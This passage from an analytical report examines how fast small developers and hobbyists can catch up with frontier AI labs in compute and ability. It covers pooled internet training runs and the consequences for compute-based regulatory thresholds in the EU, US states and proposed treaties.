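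The real-world evidence in the paper is mixed. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best score rapidly approached the best score overall. But when Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters, a rough substitute for training compute, to compare small models with the frontier, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, the theory predicted that the gap would be widest around 2027, but the largest gap they observed was in 2023 and 2024.

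A small difference in loss is also hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that an ideal observer, allowed a 5 percent chance of error, would need about 2.65/ΔL tokens of text to tell which of two models predicts it better, where ΔL is the difference in their losses. That is 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 220 after twenty years. They take this rise as a sign of convergence, but 220 tokens is only a paragraph or two.

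Unlike the difference between the two models' avoidable losses (the part above 1.7), their ratio grows by a factor of g_i^α, or 1.22, every year indefinitely. Someone who cares about how many times fewer avoidable errors the better model makes would conclude from the same equation that the leader is pulling away.

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument, which concerns models that imitate a fixed body of human text, also holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated text. They also accept that a tiny difference in average loss can hide an important skill such as arithmetic, because it affects few of the tokens in ordinary text. Small differences can also matter in a contest, where a slightly better player may win nearly every time.

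### Measures that converge and measures that do not

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026), by the same group, gives a more general answer. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the two developers eventually closes and "mighty" if it doesn't. It proves that every measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers the score. Both developers' effective compute grows without end, so both approach the highest score that compute can achieve.

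A measure P without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. The proof assumes reasonably smooth growth. Suppose the small developer's effective compute grows as a^t and the leader's as b^t. If performance is log C, the leader's advantage is t × (log b − log a), which increases every year. If performance is log log C, the advantage stays constant at log(log b / log a). Very few useful measures grow so slowly. Raising training compute from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP increases log log C only from 4.1 to 4.8.

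The same ability can often be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. A chess program's win rate against a particular opponent can't exceed 100 percent, but its strength rating can rise indefinitely. This rating is defined so that a player of strength x beats one of strength y with probability x / (x + y), so raising the win rate from 90 to 99 percent means raising the strength ratio from 9 to 99. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so the stronger programs in data centres have no advantage over the phone when playing people, although they still beat the phone itself.

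On a test, a model that moves from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy gains under one point but makes a tenth as many mistakes. By the equation for loss, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. At the middle rate, a factor of 3.9 a year, a developer with a fixed budget would halve its error rate every 3.3 years. A leader whose spending also grew by a factor of 3.5 a year would do so every 1.7 years. Both developers' scores would approach 100 percent, but the ratio between their error rates would keep growing.

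Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months. The small developer starts with GPT-4's training budget and never raises it, so its progress is 55 percent as fast. Their published constants give these values:

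| | Autumn 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, leader | 6.3 hours | 404 hours | 14,300 hours |
| Time horizon, fixed budget | 58 minutes | 9.5 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on one-hour tasks, leader | 83 percent | 99 percent | over 99.9 percent |
| Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget | 49 percent | 87 percent | 97 percent |

A customer who only needs one-hour tasks would see almost no difference between the two by 2033, but one who wants to hand over whole projects would see the leader's horizon grow from 6.5 times as long as the other's to more than 200 times. Fogelson and colleagues call these curves stylised estimates rather than forecasts. Someone with $50,000 would be much further behind than a developer with GPT-4's budget of about $100 million.

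### Which measure suits dangerous abilities

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that a bounded measure suits many dangerous abilities, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model passes a certain level. Their examples include running a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do these things reliably, a better one adds little danger. The access effect then determines when the ability spreads, and further progress by the leaders doesn't make the ability any safer.

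Other kinds of harm have no obvious upper limit. An attacker with a better model may hit more targets, work faster or adapt when defenders respond. Harm can also rise while models misbehave less often. If a model misbehaves in a fraction ε of cases, and the damage per case grows by some factor each year because models become more powerful, expected harm rises unless ε falls by at least the same factor.

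The dispute is partly about defence. Pilz and colleagues hope that large developers will use their stronger models to find and fix vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models, in which case a growing lead would offer protection. But they warn that defence may be much harder in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

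GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox illustrate a limit to this kind of defence. The defenders had already found the flaws, so a stronger model for finding them would not have helped, but getting the fixes to users faster would have. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A fixed level of ability therefore seems the better measure for a first judgement of risk, especially where defence is slow or difficult. The leaders' advantage matters where defenders can use it in time. Some dangerous tools may not need a large training run. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10^20 FLOP to train, a tenth of what a hobbyist can now buy for $2,500. They think similar biological tools could help people develop weapons.

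### Training pooled over the internet

Small actors could try to overcome their limited budgets by pooling their computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this community training from large companies' practice of linking several of their own data centres for one run. Both face slow connections, but the problem is much worse for people at home.

In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years. Pooled runs avoid most of that traffic by having each participant train alone for many steps, then send only the most important changes in compressed form.

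*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. Anyone could join, and a blockchain system checked the contributions and paid for useful ones.

But each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so these were not hobbyists. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a run closer to the idea of volunteers at home. The run used 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days. The software divided the model into seven parts so that each machine had to hold only one, and training continued even though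 machines left 607 times.

| Run | Training compute | Cost of renting the same compute | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora), July 2026 | about 3 × 10^22 FLOP | $60,000 | 17,000 |

The costs use the same assumptions as the Grok 4 estimate. The 330 machines together did about as much computing as a small firm could rent for slightly more than its $50,000 budget. They produced 63 percent as much training per unit of computing power as an H100 data centre.

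The results are good for the compute used. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, though it did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 was released in July 2023, so the largest pooled run roughly matched a model that was more than two and a half years old and had been behind the frontier even when it was released.

Since 2020, the compute used in pooled runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, Epoch AI calculates, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will, because the projects would have to attract an enormous amount of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin's network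 has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips would have been enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin pays people to take part.

From these comparisons, Epoch estimates that pooled networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, and concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Adding participants also makes training less efficient. A run with 10,000 of them might need six times as many operations as a data centre for the same result. Covenant-72B did not exceed the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch had given for earlier pooled runs, which is a small sign that growth has slowed. Pooling may let organised groups of small companies train models that none of them could afford alone, but it does little for one hobbyist.

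### Performance ceilings, secret methods and power supply

Performance ceilings, which are common on narrow tasks, help small actors catch up. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves them very little. General ability shows no such ceiling yet. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models before then.

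Demand could level off even if performance keeps improving. In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI notes that computer spending's share of the US economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000, then fell, perhaps because most people already had the computers they needed. If AI followed the same path, the leaders would stop raising their budgets and the lag would stop growing. Epoch AI expects spending to keep rising instead, because AI could replace human labour and so has a much larger market than earlier computers.

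Secret methods help the leaders. The calculations above assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Suppose that leaders' methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, but small actors learn only enough to improve theirs by a factor of 2. The small actors' r then falls from 3.9 to 2.6, and their lag in reaching a given level of ability grows by 1.7 years each year instead of 0.9. Bounded measures would still converge eventually, as Fogelson and colleagues note, provided that some progress continued to spread.

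Secrets leak out, often quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months. Epoch thinks that distillation from stronger models could also let smaller developers use several times less compute. But it doubts that leaks and distillation can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, and the small firm's disadvantage is about 20,000-fold. Leaders could also stop offering their best models to the public, which would make distillation harder.

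A shortage of electricity would mainly slow the leaders. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the head of the largest US utility says some sites could readily supply one gigawatt, but five would "take some work". According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta plans to have 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, capacity will grow about 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

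Companies can avoid the power limit at one site by training across several, each with its own power supply. Google has already trained Gemini models this way. A shortage of power is therefore more likely to slow the growth of the lag than to reverse it. A gaming computer draws too little power for the shortage to affect its owner, but a small firm that rents chips might have to pay more for them if new data centres opened late.

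## What each rate would imply for compute thresholds

Three US states have set their compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, while the lowest limit in a recent treaty proposal is 10^22 FLOP, one ten-thousandth as much. A small firm can already afford a training run of 10^22 FLOP, but at the rate AI hardware has been improving, it would have to wait about 25 years to afford one of 10^26.

### Thresholds in December 2026

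The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 FLOP as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The developer then has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules. The legal text on the Commission's *Article 51* page still had the 10^25 threshold on 27 July 2026.

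California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, counting integer as well as floating-point ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's SB 53 puts some duties on anyone who trains a model above the threshold. The law puts more on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Illinois copied both figures in SB 315, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date New York's law takes effect.

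The 10^26 threshold appeared earlier in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with that much compute to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a replacement. In July 2026 a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give larger developers more duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill had not become law by December.

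The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has proposed an international agreement with much lower limits, meant to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, lists three of them. Governments would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need government approval and oversight. Governments would also prohibit post-training, the later stages that refine a trained model, above 10^23 FLOP.

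### Years until a small actor could pay

The table below applies the waiting-time formula to a starting price of $100 million, roughly what GPT-4 cost and about half the current cost of 10^26 FLOP on rented H100 chips. Two of the table's annual cost factors come from Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Scharre assumed that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 2.1 years (a factor of 1.39 a year) and that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months (a factor of 2.7 a year). Together, these cut the cost of a fixed level of ability by a factor of 3.7 a year.

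| Annual cost factor r | What became cheaper at this rate | Rests on 1970s prices? | Years to $50,000 | Years to $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | The cheapest microprocessor, from the 4004 to the 6502 | Yes | 33 | 46 |
| 1.39 | AI hardware, in Scharre's projection | No | 23 | 32 |
| 1.45 | A small computer, from the PDP-8 to the bare Altair kit | Yes | 20 | 29 |
| 1.7 | A computer that could run BASIC, 1975 to 1977 | Yes | 14 | 20 |
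| 2.5 | Training a model as good as GPT-2, 2019 to early 2026 | No | 8 | 12 |
| 3.7 | Training to a fixed level of ability, in Scharre's projection | No | 6 | 8 |
| 6.6 | A processor like the 8080, from its list price to the 6502's | Yes | 4 | 6 |

In the rows from the 1970s, the small firm waits from 4 to 33 years, because the rows are based on different prices. Much of the factor of 6.6 comes from a one-off loss of profit margin. Replacing 1.45 with 1.29, the inflation-adjusted factor for complete systems, lengthens the small firm's wait from 20 years to 30.

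Legislators write thresholds in operations, so the factor of 1.39 is the most relevant of the three AI rates. Other estimates of hardware progress range from 1.3 to 1.49 a year, which would mean a wait of 29 years for the small firm at the slowest rate and 19 at the fastest. The factors of 2.5 and 3.7 are useful for estimating when a small actor could match the *ability* of a $100 million model. At Scharre's rates, the small firm could do so in six years with about one three-hundredth of the original operations, far below the threshold that had covered the model.

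The next table shows the cost of the compute at each threshold, using H100s rented at $3 an hour and running at 40 percent of their peak speed. It then applies the factor of 1.39 to three budgets.

| Threshold | Cost now | Years to $10 million | Years to $50,000 | Years to $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (MIRI, oversight) | $21,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose; MIRI, post-training ban) | $210,000 | 0 | 4 | 13 |
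| 10^24 (MIRI, training ban) | $2.1 million | 0 | 11 | 20 |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | $21 million | 2 | 18 | 27 |
| 10^26 (three US states) | $210 million | 9 | 25 | 34 |

Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds seven years to the wait. Using Heim and Koessler's cost estimates, which are a third as high, would shorten the waits by about three years. In either case, medium-sized companies will be able to cross the EU's higher threshold long before small firms or hobbyists can.

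The longest waits assume that chips will keep improving at the same rate for decades, which they may not. Scharre cites an analysis by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, who expected this progress to end between 2027 and 2035, when transistors would be almost as small as a silicon atom. If progress stopped at the start of 2035, a run that costs $100 million today would still cost about $7 million. Neither small actor could then afford it unless someone found another way to make operations cheaper.

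A hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to wait, and training thresholds hardly affect what they do with it. Under the EU's guidelines, a person who fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model that fits on a gaming card, a third is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost $1.7 million.

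### Scharre's projection and what has happened since

In March 2024, Scharre projected that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029, measured in 2022 dollars. Because training methods would also improve, matching the performance of a 2024 model trained with that much compute would cost around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028, when it would need only about 10^24 FLOP.

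Hardware has roughly kept to this forecast. At Scharre's rate, 10^26 FLOP should cost about $80 million in 2026, or $92 million in October 2026 dollars, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate of hardware progress implies a slightly lower cost. The rental cost of $210 million is higher partly because it is for the H100, a 2022 chip, and includes the cloud company's expenses and profit. A large developer that buys newer chips in bulk pays less per operation. Small developers usually have to rent, so the rental cost may be the better guide for them.

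Frontier training compute has grown more slowly than Scharre projected. Had the trend at the time continued, a model would first have crossed 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, although Scharre warned that the date would depend on the plans of a few companies. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model known to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Scharre's figures for 2024 and 2027 imply that the largest run in 2026 would use about 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, which is still the largest run on record.

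The forecast for performance has a mixed record. Scharre expected that matching GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 by 2026. The first figure was close to the $5.6 million reported for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, but the second looks too low. Covenant-72B, the pooled training run of March 2026, used about $1 million of compute and only roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a weaker model than GPT-4. Pooled training is inefficient, so a data centre could have done better with the same money, but meeting the forecast would have required a much better model at a quarter of the price.

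### Whether to raise or lower a threshold

A regulator could adjust a threshold for cheaper hardware, better methods or the growth of the frontier, and these adjustments would move it in different directions. The table shows how the EU's 10^25 threshold would have changed since GPT-4's release in March 2023 under three possible aims, and how a 10^26 threshold would change over the next five years. It assumes that each year better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3, the middle estimate, and hardware improves by a factor of 1.39.

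| Aim | Annual change | 10^25 threshold, adjusted from March 2023 to now | 10^26 threshold, adjusted to December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the same level of ability | Divide by 3 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^23 |
| Cover runs of the same cost | Multiply by 1.39 | 3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Cover only the frontier | Multiply by 2.5 to 5 from now on | 2 × 10^26 | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |

A threshold that follows the frontier would have risen about 24-fold so far, matching the increase in training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4. By the end of 2031, it would be more than 20,000 times as high as one that follows a fixed level of ability.

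Lowering a threshold makes sense if a certain level of ability is dangerous regardless of how many operations produced it. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 matched its ability 21 months later with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. Scharre suggests that a 10^26 threshold may need to come down over time if, for example, models trained with that much compute can help people make biological weapons. If the models prove harmless, or if society finds ways to protect itself, their spread may not be a problem.

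A falling threshold would soon apply to small developers. With better methods and cheaper hardware combined, the small firm would reach the threshold in about six years instead of 25. The regulator might then have too many developers to track, as export officials did with computers in the 1990s. The rate at which methods improve is also too uncertain for a fixed schedule of reductions. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 a year, the 2031 threshold should be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but if it falls by a factor of 10, the threshold should be 10^21, which a hobbyist can already afford. The regulator would have to test models below the threshold to learn which rate was closer.

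A regulator that mainly wants to spare small developers should double the threshold every 2.1 years as hardware improves, so that the cost of reaching it stays the same. But a developer just below the threshold could then use about four times as much effective compute each year as the year before, so the rule would gradually exempt abilities that it once covered.

A threshold that follows the frontier must rise fastest, and it keeps the number of regulated developers small. The EU's law appears to have this aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The same clause lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as examples of developments to consider, without specifying whether they should raise the threshold or lower it.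 Officials who raise a limit to follow the market may never examine what they have exempted, as GAO complained about computer exports.

Scharre also makes a case for leaving the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If frontier models reach 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s, matching them with 10^26 FLOP would take about five more years of improvements in methods. A fixed threshold would therefore cover anyone who tried to match those models sooner. Scharre thinks this could slow the spread of dangerous abilities with little burden on small developers, since a 10^26 FLOP run would cost tens of millions of dollars throughout the 2020s. The argument is stronger for a rule that restricts model release than for the state laws, which mainly require developers to publish information and report incidents.

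In the EU, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted an increase to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

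### How many models will cross a fixed threshold

Epoch AI has forecast how many models will exceed various fixed compute thresholds. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the sizes of other training runs, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as they have been since 2010, and counted how many models would pass each threshold.

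| Scenario | Largest AI cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends, with frontier training compute growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction, but investment then levels off after disappointing progress. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds.

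So far, the conservative scenario looks closest. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 law firm note, puts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at only "a handful". Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP also suggests a low count. But developers rarely publish their training compute, so some models may have crossed the threshold without outsiders knowing.

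The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. Epoch's forecasts leave out many models at even lower thresholds because they cover only "notable" ones, such as those that set records or attract many citations. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. MIRI's requirement for oversight starts at 10^22 FLOP, so it would apply to even more runs.

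A count of models can also overstate or understate a regulator's work. One company may train several models and use the same safety procedures for all of them. But Epoch counts a model and its later refinements once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are a single entry, although a regulator might want to test them separately.

### Compute used to run a model

A training threshold does not count the operations used to run a model after training. This omission has become more important since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024. According to Ruiloba Portilla, reasoning improved scores on some tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that such gains could undermine training thresholds, since a developer could stay below the limit and use more compute to run the model instead.

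Ruiloba Portilla tested this by comparing models' scores with the number of tokens they used. To reach 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, the test of graduate-level science, the best models trained with around 10^25 FLOP used about 111,000 tokens. Those trained with a tenth as much compute used 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but 14-fold is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within the range of an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using 10 to 100 times as much compute to run a model could replace a tenfold increase in training compute.

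The substitution has limits. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens. The gain from extra tokens also depends on the task. Of two models that OpenAI released together, the larger was trained with nine times as much compute. It gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service tasks. Since extra tokens help small models least on the hardest work, Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should allow for some gain from reasoning.

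A regulator worried about what a 10^26 FLOP model can do would have to set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP to leave a tenfold margin for reasoning. The margin matters most for people who need only a few good answers. A company with millions of customers couldn't afford to pay for 14 times as many tokens on every question, but an attacker looking for one vulnerability easily could.

Ord's second concern is that a developer could let a model reason at length, train another model of the same size on its best answers, and then repeat the process. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies are doing this repeatedly, but the conditions for it are improving. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of tests has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. A regulator could respond by counting the operations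 used to generate training data, but that would be hard to enforce if the data came from another company's model.

### Company size, spending, ability and reach

A fixed compute threshold can be both too broad and too narrow. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, warned that its threshold might eventually cover routine models while missing small, efficient ones with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Legislators have since combined compute with other measures, mostly company size.

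The $500 million revenue test in the three state laws addresses the first problem. If 10^26 FLOP ever becomes cheap, small firms that train at that scale will have only the basic duties. But revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this the "Ilya loophole", apparently after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Such a company could train frontier models for years without qualifying as a large developer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft would have widened the loophole by exempting developers with revenue below $50 million from all the frontier rules.

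The FRONTIER Act, as the post describes it, closes the loophole in two ways. Its lowest tier has no revenue requirement, so a developer must publish information and report incidents from the day it trains a model above the bill's compute threshold. The higher tiers also consider spending on AI development, however the company records it. Roughly five companies would be in the top tier and have to hire an independent organisation for ongoing checks.

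The New York legislature's original bill used only a spending test, covering developers that spent more than $100 million a year on compute, but the final version replaced this with California's revenue test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the change reduced the number of companies with the heavier duties and may make it easier to comply with both states' laws.

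Spending and revenue tests adjust automatically for cheaper hardware. A company with a $100 million compute budget can buy more operations each year, but it stays under the same rules. But these tests miss efficient developers. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost about one-eighteenth of New York's proposed limit, though its total spending was higher. Inflation also lowers a fixed dollar limit in real terms, but much more slowly than hardware progress erodes a limit in FLOP.

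Testing a model's abilities directly would avoid these problems, because the abilities cause the harm. But a developer can't test a model before training it, and Scharre points out that nobody can reliably predict the abilities of a new frontier model. Better prompts, or several models working together, can also reveal abilities that the first tests missed. Compute is easier to estimate in advance, so a regulator can use it to decide which models to examine before test results are available.

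The EU combines the two measures. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can present evidence that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and if the European Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. In principle this deals with both of the critics' complaints about SB 1047, but the Commission will have more appeals to judge as more models cross the threshold, and it also has to notice capable models below the threshold that nobody has reported.

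A fourth possibility is to count a model's users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined this idea for the Commission's research centre in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, they reasoned that a model used by very many people can influence society on a large scale. Counting users would identify a popular model whatever its training cost, but would miss a model that a few people use to design a weapon. Developers also can't count users who run downloaded copies on their own computers.
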